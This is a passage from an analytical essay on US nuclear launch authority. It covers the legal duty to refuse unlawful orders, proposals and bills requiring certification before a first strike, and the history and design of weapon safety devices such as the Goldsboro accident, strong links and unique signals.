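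Strategic Command's lawyers teach the same presumption. In the 2018 briefing, they told staff to refuse clearly illegal orders but said that subordinates ordinarily have no obligation to second-guess their superiors on proportionality, which may be the test a nuclear strike is most likely to fail.

Codes and legal judgments therefore have opposite defaults:

| Result of the check | Code | Legality |
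|---|---|---|
| Positive | The code matches, and the weapon unlocks | Someone finds the order lawful, and it proceeds |
| None, or unclear | Nobody enters a code, and the weapon stays locked | Nobody has judged the order, or the lawyers disagree, and it proceeds |
| Negative | The code is wrong, and the weapon stays locked | The order is manifestly unlawful, and officers must refuse it |

The main difference is in the middle row, where a weapon without a valid code stays locked but an order goes ahead unless someone finds it illegal. Even in the last row, the lock works by itself, whereas an illegal order is stopped only if an officer recognizes that it is illegal and is willing to act. Officers who are unsure whether an order is lawful may assume it is and carry it out, although planners who are unsure whether a building is civilian must assume it is and spare it.

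There are good reasons for the presumption. If every order needed a fresh legal finding, one hesitant lawyer could block retaliation during a real attack. Rubio worried about "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command who would disobey any order they disagreed with. McKeon thought four-star officers and the defense secretary should decide whether an order is lawful, rather than a 23-year-old lieutenant in a launch center. Strategic Command's lawyers have also argued that following the law helps deterrence, because crews who trust the legal review are more likely to obey an order.

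These reasons hold only if somebody above the crew has judged the order. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies nuclear command, told the senators that officers presume orders from competent authority to be legal. The crew can rely on the commander, while the commander relies on lawyers who approved the plan years ago and on the White House's account of current events. Each may be acting reasonably even though nobody has checked the order against the facts.

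### Would a commander refuse?

Kehler told the committee that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that a presidential order to use nuclear weapons must be legal. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether he would have disobeyed a presidential order for a first strike that failed the test of proportionality, and Kehler said yes. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, expressed a similar view four days later at a security forum in Canada, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*.

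Kehler's account is strongest for an unprompted order. Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes the president, because an attack seems to be coming, from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second case, there is time, and the president needs many people to cooperate. Kehler later told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked himself whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. If not, he would have paused and asked the president to explain. He thought it implausible, though theoretically possible, that the officers who take such a call would simply carry out an illegal order.

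Kehler was less sure what would follow a refusal. He told Senator Ron Johnson that he would have told the president he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon said the president would probably tell the defense secretary to order the commander to launch. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace either of them, although McKeon thought the country would by then be in a constitutional crisis.

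Hyten had described his role more modestly at his confirmation hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2016), he said the commander's job was to give advice and that the authority to order a launch lay elsewhere. A commander in that role could still refuse an illegal order, but would have no general power to approve or reject orders.

The speakers at the 2019 seminar doubted that refusal would work at any level when time was short. Nicolas had explained that crews verify where an order came from and are badly placed to judge anything else. DeRosa was not sure how legal advice would reach a president who had minutes to respond to a warning. Both lawyers thought it would be hard to decide during a crisis whether an order was manifestly unlawful.

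In January 2026, the *New York Times* asked President Trump whether there were any limits on his global powers, and he said that only his own morality and his own mind could stop him. He was not talking specifically about nuclear weapons. In March, during the US war with Iran, Goldsmith quoted the remark in his essay for Executive Functions and argued that nothing else would constrain Trump's use of nuclear weapons there either. Goldsmith wrote that most international lawyers would consider most, if not all, nuclear strikes in that war illegal, but he seriously doubted that officers would refuse an order on those grounds.

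Goldsmith bases his argument on a recent case in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel upheld military strikes on boats. The office relied, without questioning it, on Trump's claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which Goldsmith considers legally dubious. According to the *Times* report that Goldsmith quotes, the lawyers seem to have taken the White House's version of the facts at face value. He expects government lawyers to do the same if a president claims a need to use nuclear weapons.

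If he is right, a nuclear order could arrive with a legal opinion that already approves it. An officer could then hardly call the order patently illegal, even if the facts in the opinion were wrong. The legal check would rest on an account of the facts supplied by the person it was supposed to check, the same difficulty Hering faced at a lower level.

Goldsmith's forecast extrapolates from boat strikes to nuclear war, and officers might well demand more justification for killing a million people than for sinking a boat. Kehler's confidence is no better tested, since no president has given the kind of order he described. The two men are also thinking of different situations. Kehler is most persuasive about a president who orders a strike in anger when there is no crisis, and Goldsmith about one who is already at war and has lawyers ready to help. Weaver, who largely agrees with Kehler about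 the first situation, told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against a president who is erratic in a war. That seems the more serious gap, because war makes necessity easier to argue and makes any order seem more plausible.

### Schlesinger in 1974, Milley in 2021

Senior officials have twice reportedly tried to place someone else between a president and the launch crews.

The first was James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the last months of Richard Nixon's presidency, when Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically. In one version, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs not to carry out the president's military orders without checking with Schlesinger first. In another, he told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before executing a nuclear launch order. Knight-Boyle gives the second version as fact, but Goldsmith and Bauer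 note that the record remains contested. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what commanders would have done.

The second was General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs when Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. He also gathered the officers who handle nuclear orders. *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (Trachtenberg, 2021) quotes the account of this meeting in *Peril*, by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Milley reminded the officers that only the president could order a strike, told them to follow the procedure no matter who called, and added, "And I'm part of that procedure." He then had each officer confirm that he understood.

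Trachtenberg, a former deputy undersecretary of defense, objected that this could suggest a launch required the chairman's involvement or approval. By law the chairman advises the president and does not command forces. Orders go from the president to the defense secretary and then to the commander of Strategic Command. Trachtenberg is right about the law, but the words in the book do not amount to a claim of veto power. Milley seems to have asked to be on the call, where he could have advised against a strike but not forbidden it.

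Neither Schlesinger nor Milley could give the officers below him a new legal ground for refusing an order. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would have had no obligation to follow either man's instruction, and that Schlesinger or Milley might have been able to do little once someone called. If the president had insisted, the officers would still have been under the ordinary rule, which is to obey unless the order is manifestly unlawful.

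### An order that is lawful and unwise

Suppose Congress has declared war on a nuclear-armed country, and the president orders a strike on a desert air base with one small nuclear weapon. The base is a military objective, destroying it would bring a definite advantage, and few civilians live nearby. The lawyers approve the strike, but everyone else on the call believes the enemy will respond by destroying an American city.

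The legal tests do not clearly forbid this order. Proportionality compares an attack's harm to civilians with its military advantage, and it is far from obvious that the enemy's later retaliation belongs in that comparison. The declared policy of using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances does not bind the president, so it gives an officer no grounds to refuse.

Kehler described three duties: to give military advice, to raise concerns, and then to follow a legal order or refuse an illegal one. In this case a commander could still advise and object as forcefully as he liked, and the delay might give the president time to reconsider. If the president didn't change course, the third duty would require the commander to launch.

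He also could not object that the president had decided carelessly. Senator Bob Corker, the committee's chairman, asked Kehler about an order that had arrived unexpectedly, without any discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler replied that he had never felt he had to vet orders through the council. When Johnson asked whether skipping the usual process made an order illegal, Kehler said it did not, but that the commander would still have to determine whether the order was legal.

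The remaining option is to disobey without a legal excuse. Goldsmith and Bauer note that anyone between the president and the launch crews could refuse, at the risk of dismissal or court-martial. In the case of the desert air base, a court that convicted the officer would be applying the law correctly.

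## Proposals to require certification before a nuclear first strike

An officer who refuses a presidential order on legal grounds risks a court later disagreeing with him. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor there, want two Cabinet members to determine whether the order is legal before it reaches the officer. They proposed this in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), five days after the Senate hearing at which Kehler testified, and developed it more fully in *The President and the Bomb* (2018).

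### Two signatures from the Cabinet

Betts and Waxman's rule would apply to first use, meaning any nuclear strike that does not answer an enemy's nuclear attack. Besides the president's codes, such an order would need two written certificates. The secretary of defense would certify that the order is valid, meaning only that it definitely comes from the president. The attorney general would certify that it is within the president's authority and otherwise legal. Alternates could sign when needed. Betts and Waxman would also accept a weaker certificate from the attorney general, confirming that a meaningful legal review had taken place without vouching for its conclusion.

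The defense secretary's certificate is an authority check, which the codes already provide. Its main purpose is to bring the secretary into the decision. Only the attorney general checks compliance, and that check covers only the law. Both officials could honestly sign for the strike in the earlier example, a lawful attack on a desert air base that everyone expects to lead to the loss of an American city.

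The two officials could still argue with the president while the lawyers worked. Betts and Waxman count on that delay. They call today's optional consultation a speed bump and say the system needs a circuit breaker. If the officials held up an irrational order long enough, the vice president and the Cabinet might have time to invoke the Twenty-Fifth Amendment.

A refusal to certify the order would not physically prevent a launch, because the codes would still match. But an officer who doubted the order could point to the missing certificate instead of relying on his own reading of the law. Betts and Waxman say this would put insubordination "on firmer legal footing". This may be the most useful part of their scheme, because a colonel who can't settle the legality of a strike in ten minutes can still see at once whether there is a certificate.

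An executive order or a statute could establish the rule. An executive order would meet less resistance from people who dislike congressional meddling, but the president could waive it. Betts and Waxman reply that once two departments had built the rule into their routines, a president could not drop it quickly without raising alarm inside them. A statute would give officers more confidence, but the White House might declare it unconstitutional and refuse to be bound.

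### Two bills in Congress

The bill closest to this idea is the *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (H.R. 3564), which U.S. Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025. It leaves out the attorney general. The defense secretary alone would certify to five party leaders in the House and Senate, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision is "valid and legal". Without the certificate, no federal money could be spent on the strike. The party leaders would receive the certificate but not vote on it, so the check on the president would belong to the defense secretary, a presidential appointee. Peters's office nevertheless describes the bill, in a one-page backgrounder, as a way for Congress to check the president.

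The secretary would not have to certify a strike during a declared war, a response to a nuclear attack, or a launch after US warning systems had detected a missile heading for American or allied territory. Circumstances could also change during the seven days a certificate remained valid. A certificate that was accurate on Monday could cover a strike on Sunday, even if the enemy had agreed to a ceasefire on Thursday.

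Senator Ed Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would bar spending on a first strike unless Congress has declared war and the declaration "expressly authorizes such strike". Members would not have to affirm anything about the law of armed conflict, and they could vote no because they thought the strike unwise. The strike would be illegal if they voted no or never voted. The launch codes would still work, but Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, reads the bill as empowering commanders to reject a first-strike order without proof of congressional authorization.

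Markey's bill would be hard to satisfy. SAN's *Trump's 'Epic Fury' triggers legal questions around executive authority* noted in March 2026 that the United States has not formally declared war since World War II. The looser authorizations Congress has passed since then would not meet the bill's requirements. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly, in a *Q&A*, that requiring a declaration was a good step, but that a conflict could last for years before a president made an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons. The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring express authorization, but a declaration that allowed nuclear use in general terms at the start of a war might still cover a strike years later.

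Markey's bill treats any nuclear attack as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Because the test depends on what the two officials report, the president would not need a vote in Congress if they confirmed an attack that never happened.

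Neither bill has advanced. As of June 2026, U.S. Congress records showed no action on Markey's bill after its referral to committee in January 2025, and its House companion had also gone no further than referral. Markey drafted the same restriction as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill in *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Peters's bill went to two House committees, according to its U.S. Congress record, and International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* still described it as a proposal in April 2026.

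Support for Markey's approach seems to have shrunk. Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) counted 82 House and 13 Senate cosponsors for an earlier version of the bill. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* gives 26 and 7 for the current version and reports that it has had no hearings. Congress adjourned at the end of September 2026 until after the midterm elections, and any bill not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

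### Officials whom the president cannot dismiss

Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, called the president's sole authority risky and unnecessary. In their summary at CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, they recommended requiring one or more other officials to agree before the military carries out a nuclear order.

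Gronlund (2025) proposed one version in a memo addressed to President Trump. Only the president could order a nuclear attack, and the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, would both have to agree to it. The Pentagon could reach them through a tracking system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency operates, and could include them in the briefing that follows a warning of attack.

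The vice president and the Speaker would only have to affirm that they agree. They could therefore block the desert air base strike because they thought it foolish, which neither of Betts and Waxman's certificates allows. The president could not fire them. But they would have no written rule for when to refuse, so nobody could show that a veto was mistaken or partisan. The proposal changes who may give the order, from one person to three acting together, more than it tests the order itself.

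Gronlund's rule also covers retaliation, so the vice president and the Speaker might have to answer within the same few minutes as the president.

### Fisher's volunteer

The Harvard law professor Roger Fisher wanted to make the decision harder for the president himself. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* traces his idea to a 1981 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Neatorama (2015) quotes a passage in which Fisher imagined a president at a staff meeting approving "SIOP Plan One", an option in the US nuclear war plan. He thought such jargon made the deaths seem remote.

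Fisher suggested implanting the launch code in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the president and carry a butcher knife. To fire nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. *Roger Fisher on proxy murder* (siawyoung) reports that Fisher's friends in the Pentagon objected that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that he "might never push the button."

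Fisher's is the only one of these schemes in which a refusal would physically stop the strike, because a president who could not kill the volunteer would not have the code. But nobody would have to affirm anything about the order, and the code would be the same whether the target was a city or an empty airfield. A president who believed a false alarm might reluctantly kill the volunteer to save millions of people, and a cruel president might do it easily. Killing the volunteer would show how determined the president was, which is a poor guide to whether the strike is right.

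The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What someone must affirm or do | Can anyone stop a lawful but unwise strike? | Does it cover retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary: the order is the president's. Attorney general: it is legal | Only by delaying it | No |
| Peters's bill | Defense secretary: the decision is valid and legal | Only by delaying it | No |
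| Markey's bill | Congress declares war and authorizes the strike | Yes, Congress can | No, once two officials confirm an attack |
| Gronlund | Vice president and Speaker agree | Yes, either can | Yes |
| Fisher | The president kills a volunteer | Only the president, by backing down | Yes |

### Time, deterrence and the Constitution

Opponents worry that getting extra signatures would take time the country does not have. Betts and Waxman reply that their rule would not slow retaliation. The Arms Control Association reports that most experts would keep the president's sole authority when the United States is already under nuclear attack.

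Betts and Waxman concede one difficult case, a preemptive strike against an enemy who is about to launch. They reject preventive war almost entirely, and even for preemption they argue that the president has little need to go first, because American forces can survive a first strike and retaliate. They would rather prepare conventional weapons for preemption, but admit that these might not destroy the whole enemy arsenal. They judge that starting an unnecessary nuclear war would be worse, though people living within range of the surviving missiles could reasonably disagree.

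Limiting the rule to first use addresses most of the concern about time, but it also removes the check in a false alarm. If screens show incoming missiles, the president believes he is retaliating. Peters's bill explicitly exempts this case. Betts and Waxman list false warnings from malfunctioning sensors among the dangers that extra signatures would guard against. The signatures do seem to guard against a false sign that an enemy is preparing to attack, but a false sign that the attack has begun would presumably exempt the order from their rule.

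*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) also objects on grounds of deterrence, replying to Betts and Waxman that the existing system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record counts for something, but no president in those years is known to have given the kind of order the proposal is meant to stop. The proposal would also leave the threat to retaliate unchanged. The objection is stronger for America's allies, because NATO strategy has always kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first, and an enemy might doubt that an attorney general would certify a first strike. Betts and Waxman answer that the option would remain, and that relying on officers to disobey would also endanger the deterrent's credibility.

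Critics say the president's constitutional power as commander in chief bars Congress from attaching conditions to his orders to the military. Betts and Waxman say that Congress's powers to declare war and regulate the military arguably let it make sure his orders are lawful, as long as it does not take military options away completely. They expect the courts to avoid the question. They note that presidents regularly send Congress the notices required by the War Powers Resolution of 1973 while disputing whether that law binds them.

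That precedent looks weaker now. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, reports that the Trump administration has denied that Congress can limit its power through recent defense statutes, or has refused outright to follow congressional direction. The article proposes funding decisions, oversight and impeachment as remedies, all of which take far longer than a launch.

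### Certifiers who can lose their jobs

The president appoints and can dismiss both of the certifiers Betts and Waxman propose. The attorney general also heads the Justice Department, whose lawyers relied on the White House's version of the facts when they upheld the boat strikes. If an attorney general refused to sign, the president could fire him and ask the alternate to sign. The dismissal would take time and cause alarm, which is part of what Betts and Waxman want, but a determined president might well still get the certificate.

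*Nuclear war shouldn't be up to any one person* (2022), an op-ed on Hot Air, proposes requiring concurrence from a Senate-confirmed official, such as the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If the Senate had confirmed neither, the role might pass to the Speaker or the president pro tempore. This would keep a president from relying on a handpicked acting secretary, but not on a loyalist the Senate had confirmed. In a letter to President Biden reported by TheBlaze, House Democrats suggested adding the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the secretary of state, who are also presidential appointees, to the two certifiers.

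The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the president consult advisers, including the attorney general, instead of needing their certification. Consultation is easier to reconcile with the commander-in-chief power because the president could still ignore the advice.

### What a lock would receive

None of these proposals changes the weapon itself. Suppose engineers built Betts and Waxman's rule into it, so that the president, the defense secretary and the attorney general each had a code. If *k*ₚ, *k*ᴅ and *k*ᴀ are the codes they enter:

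L(*k*ₚ, *k*ᴅ, *k*ᴀ) = arming circuits complete, if all three codes match the stored values; otherwise they stay open.

The new lock would be no more complicated in principle than early combination locks, whose code could be split between two people. It would also reverse the present default on legality, because the weapon would stay locked until the attorney general entered his code.

The certifying official's code would reveal nothing more about the strike than the president's does. The lock would open for the same digits whether the official entered them after two hours with the best lawyers in his department or because the president had threatened to fire him. It would also open if someone had stolen the code, or if he was careful and honest but misinformed. Gronlund and Wright explain in Inkstick's *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more* that the preplanned options are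 nominally legal only under specified circumstances.

The lock could therefore confirm that someone had entered the attorney general's code, but not that the approval was right. In the earlier notation, his code is another credential *c*, and any compliance check is left to his own judgment. Whitlark, who opposes limits on presidential launch authority, describes Betts and Waxman's proposal as "additional authentication" of the president's order. This is an accurate description of what the lock would do, though it understates the attorney general's role.

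Engineers could improve the certificate by tying it to one strike plan and making it expire after an hour, so that nobody could use it to release a different strike. They could also attach the full legal opinion and have the lock confirm that nobody had altered it. But the lock, like Hering, would have no way to check the facts in the opinion.

The exception for retaliation means the lock would need a way to open without the attorney general's code, because always requiring it might block a response to a real nuclear attack. The lock cannot detect an attack, so someone would have to enter another code to indicate that one was under way. Anyone who held that code along with the president's and the defense secretary's could then bypass the attorney general in peacetime.

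### Three reviewers and one warning

A person's approval can still be good evidence that an order is right, and several approvals can be better evidence than one. How much better depends on whether the reviewers make mistakes independently. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

Suppose three officials review each order, and each misses a bad order one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

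0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that each official's errors come from the same false warning. On the one occasion in ten when it misleads the first official, it misleads the other two as well, so all three miss the bad order about one time in ten. Two extra signatures have added almost nothing.

Real cases would fall in between. Suppose half of each official's errors come from a shared false warning and the rest are independent. The warning then leads all three officials to approve a bad order 5 percent of the time, and their independent errors add only about 0.01 percent. The total is about fifty times the rate for fully independent officials, even though each official errs no more often.

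Extra reviewers also block more proper orders. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a proper order one time in twenty, independently of the others, three reviewers will stop about one proper order in seven. That is a serious drawback under the always/never requirement, and it is another reason to confine certification to first use.

The certifiers' independence would depend on what has gone wrong. If the president is drunk or furious, an attorney general or a Speaker probably isn't, so a second opinion is very valuable. But if the president has been misled, the others probably have been too. Gronlund would bring the vice president and the Speaker into the same Pentagon briefing as the president, and Betts and Waxman do not give their certifiers a separate source of intelligence. In the mixed example, adding a fourth official to the same call would leave the rate at about one in twenty. At least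 one reviewer would need evidence that did not come from the same warning to lower it.

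## Nuclear devices that test physical conditions before acting

Some nuclear weapons contain an environmental sensing device, which blocks arming until it senses physical conditions expected in intended use, such as a missile's acceleration. The rocket motor produces that acceleration, so the device does not rely on an attorney general or anyone else to certify it. Such hardware does test circumstances, but mostly those of the weapon's own motion.

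### Acceleration, free fall, deceleration

A long-range missile's rocket motors accelerate the warhead hard for several minutes. After the motors burn out, the warhead coasts through space in free fall, and an onboard accelerometer reads close to zero. The warhead then enters the atmosphere, where the air slows it violently. According to the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the sensing device allows arming only if it detects these effects in the right order and within set limits.

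The limits matter because accidents also produce acceleration. Suppose a truck carrying a warhead hits a wall at 25 meters per second and stops in a twentieth of a second. The deceleration is about 50 times that of gravity. A missile might average only 4 times gravity, but over three minutes that adds about 7 kilometers per second to its speed. A device that requires sustained acceleration would respond to the launch and not to the crash, even though the crash has the higher peak. (These figures are illustrative.)

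In the earlier notation, the device takes part of the state of the world, *s*, as its input:

E(*s*) = yes, if the acceleration, free fall and deceleration recorded in *s* come in order and within limits.

A PAL has no such input. The sensing device therefore checks compliance with the narrow rule that a weapon may arm only after it has flown as its designers intended. This check doesn't require a credential or a prediction.

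Designers chose different conditions for different weapons. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, mentions the Genie, an air-to-air missile that had to speed up and slow down before it armed, and bombs that could not arm below a certain altitude. Sensing these conditions also hinders a thief, because someone who stole only the warhead would have to launch it in the expected way. But Elliott adds that such sensing prevents an accidental detonation only if the accident doesn't include a launch or a release.

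### Two bombs over Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber was flying over North Carolina on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Its right wing failed, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as it broke up near Goldsboro.

The fullest public account of what happened inside the bombs comes from Sandia, the US laboratory that engineers the arming and safety systems of nuclear weapons. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces an extract from a once-classified 1987 Sandia review, which describes the sequence in the first bomb as follows.

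A pin kept the bomb's generator from supplying power. The crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a cord, but it was unlikely to come out by accident because it had to move horizontally. As the aircraft broke up, its bomb bay twisted enough to pull the pin, arming the generator. When the bomb fell away, it pulled free of a cable, and the generator began to supply power. The bomb's air-pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, a timer ran, and the low-voltage and high-voltage batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

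The bomb did not explode because one more switch, the ready-safe switch, was still at "safe". The crew could move it from the cockpit with a 28-volt signal.

| Arming condition | What it normally indicated | What happened to the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The pin leaves the generator | The crew has pulled it | The twisting bomb bay pulled it |
| The cable comes free | The bomb has left the aircraft | It had |
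| The pressure switches operate | The bomb is falling through the right heights | It was |
| The timer runs out | The bomb is clear of the aircraft | It was |
| The crush switch closes | The bomb has hit its target | It hit a field |
| The ready-safe switch moves to "armed" | The crew has armed the bomb | The switch stayed at "safe" |

In the popular account, the safety devices failed one after another until a single switch was left. This account is based mainly on a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Jones found that three of four "fail safe" devices failed. He wrote the memo to correct an earlier popular version, which had overstated the bomb's yield, among other errors. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* describes the memo but still gives the yield as 24 megatons, about six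 times Wellerstein's figure.

"Failed" is also misleading about the devices, because the pressure switches, the timer and the crush switch responded correctly to a bomb that was falling and then hit the ground. The 1987 review calls the whole sequence a natural consequence of falling free with an armed generator. According to an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that all but one switch operated.

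The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact also turned the indicator on its arming switch from "safe" to "armed". Official accounts of this bomb have changed. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) carried an early summary of Sandia's investigation report, according to which the bomb could have detonated if the impact had not also damaged the switch contacts. But the timer had never activated the high-voltage battery, and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), updated two days after it was first posted, concludes that the bomb was not close to detonation. The first bomb came closer to detonating, although it landed almost intact.

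Sandia's writers disagree about whether the second bomb's conventional explosives detonated. The 1987 review reports that they detonated on impact, whereas *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports that no explosion occurred.

### What the switches stood in for

The designers wanted the bomb to explode only if a crew had decided to drop it on a target. No instrument can measure a decision, so they measured things that normally follow from one, such as a fall through certain air pressures and an impact. This works well in ordinary operations because bombs rarely leave an aircraft unless somebody releases them. At Goldsboro, a broken wing released the bombs, and most of the measurements were the same as they would have been in an attack.

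Plummer and Greenwood draw the same lesson from the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s. They write that accidents frequently mimic weapon delivery, and they ask how a bomb could distinguish a deliberate release from an accidental one. Measuring the fall more accurately would not have helped. A second pressure switch would have closed along with the first, like a second official who has heard the same false warning.

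A falling bomb passes through the right pressures whether or not anyone meant to drop it. The ready-safe switch helped because it depended on a signal from the cockpit, which falling alone does not produce.

The switch was still a weak safeguard. According to the Sandia film, switches of this type had operated inadvertently in some thirty incidents. A steady 28 volts is also easy to produce by accident, since aircraft run on it, and Plummer and Greenwood note that a fire can destroy insulation and put that voltage across a safety device's terminals. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion in North Carolina. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes Jones's conclusion that the bomb did not have adequate safety for airborne alert.

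That criticism holds even if the first bomb was safer than the headlines suggested, because most of its arming conditions had already been met and its safety depended on a stray wire not touching the wrong terminal.

### An isolated region with two strong links

Early designers relied partly on damage from an accident to make a weapon safe. They assumed, for example, that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuits. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw, because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. Damage that designers expected to disable a weapon might instead connect two parts that were supposed to stay apart.

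In the later US approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety, engineers put the components essential for detonation in an isolated region, surrounded by a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. This way, no one has to predict how most of the weapon will behave in a wreck. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, so there has to be a way through it.

Two switches called strong links control whether energy can reach a nuclear weapon's detonators. Each isolates the firing circuits until it receives a particular input that is hard to imitate. An operator's coded input closes the first link, and a signal that matches the proper trajectory closes the second. The links are in series, so both must be closed for energy to pass. Elliott writes that the trajectory signal is stored inside the weapon and can reach the second link only through the first.

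A long enough fire will destroy any barrier. The isolated region therefore also contains weak links, which are parts that detonation requires and that fail early. A typical weak link is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so it should stop working before the strong links or the barrier fail.

The physicist Sidney Drell, who chaired a panel on warhead safety for Congress in 1990, gave figures for this design. Tests and analysis give confidence that, over a very broad range of accidents, a single strong link isolates the warhead to better than one part in a thousand. The requirement is a probability of less than one in a million, so the design uses two independent links:

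1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently, so engineers give the two links different mechanisms and different signals. The parts around the links can't always be made independent, however. Plummer and Greenwood report that there is not always room to give each link its own kind of weak link. If an accident had one chance in 10,000 of defeating both links through a shared cause, that alone would be a hundred times the permitted risk, however good each link was.

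An accident like Goldsboro also weakens the calculation, because a bomb that falls from the right height in the right way can meet the trajectory test even when the trajectory link works correctly. Only the intent link then keeps the weapon safe, and on Drell's figures the chance of failure is below one in a thousand rather than one in a million. The design is still a great improvement on a switch that any 28-volt wire could move.

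Upgrading the stockpile took decades. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest US weapons still had no strong links of this type. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a government plant had built its thousandth strong link for the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead.

### Twenty-four right turns

The input to a strong link is called a unique signal, which in modern designs is a 24-bit sequence. The Sandia report *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes it as 24 separate events, each of type A or type B, and compares it to a maze with 24 forks and no way back. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong one locks it in a safe condition.

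There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. If an accident generated A and B events like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of producing the right sequence would be about one in 16.8 million. But accidents don't toss fair coins. Spray and Cooper show the danger with a bad pattern, 23 As followed by one B. Suppose damaged equipment produces an A 23 times out of 24. The chance of this pattern is then

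(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about one in 64. A pattern with 12 of each removes this weakness. An accident that favors either type is then less likely to produce the sequence than a fair coin would be.

A pattern with equal numbers of A and B can still be too regular. A loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce A, B, A, B and so on, and might complete an alternating pattern every time. So the designers also balance how often each type follows the other, limit runs of the same type to four, and look for any remaining regularity.

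The signal travels from an operator to the weapon through cables and computers that may be on fire. Spray and Cooper require that none of this equipment store the correct pattern. If the aircraft's computer held all 24 events, one faulty command could release the whole sequence, and the calculation above would no longer apply. They prefer to store the pattern on a separate object, such as a memory key or a card, that the operator inserts only when the weapon is to be used.

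They also object to keyboards. On one older system, crews typed eight characters and a device expanded them into the full sequence of 47 events. This made the signal easier to enter, but the device could not pass on most of the wrong sequences, including simple alternation, that would have locked the strong link. That removed many of the link's chances to fail safe.

### Intent without identity

An intent signal does not work like a password, despite its name. The clearest evidence is that the pattern is usually unclassified. In a typical strong link, steel teeth represent the pattern, and it stays the same for the life of the device. A PAL code would be worthless if it stayed the same for years and anyone could look it up.

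The push-and-turn cap on a medicine bottle works in a similar way. The instructions are printed on the lid because the cap is meant to prevent unintended opening. Any adult who can read them can open the bottle, including one who has no right to the medicine.

Publishing the pattern does not make a strong link less safe, because fires, lightning and falling wreckage would still have to generate 24 correct events in order. A person, however, could look them up. Spray and Cooper make this distinction when they discuss the seals and indicators on the operator's panel, which serve "a safety, not security, function" and guard against a well-meaning person who fiddles with the controls rather than a determined adversary. They add that encrypting the signal does nothing for safety in an accident, though it may be necessary for security.

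In the notation of the authority check, the intent signal contains no credential *c*. It shows that somebody deliberately entered the pattern or that the system has badly malfunctioned, but not who entered it or whether they had permission. The PAL has to supply that information. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) likewise treats safety, security and use control as three separate disciplines.

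The boundary between them is not perfect. A thief still has to get the right signal to both links, so, as Elliott points out, strong links also make unauthorized use harder, though this is a side benefit.

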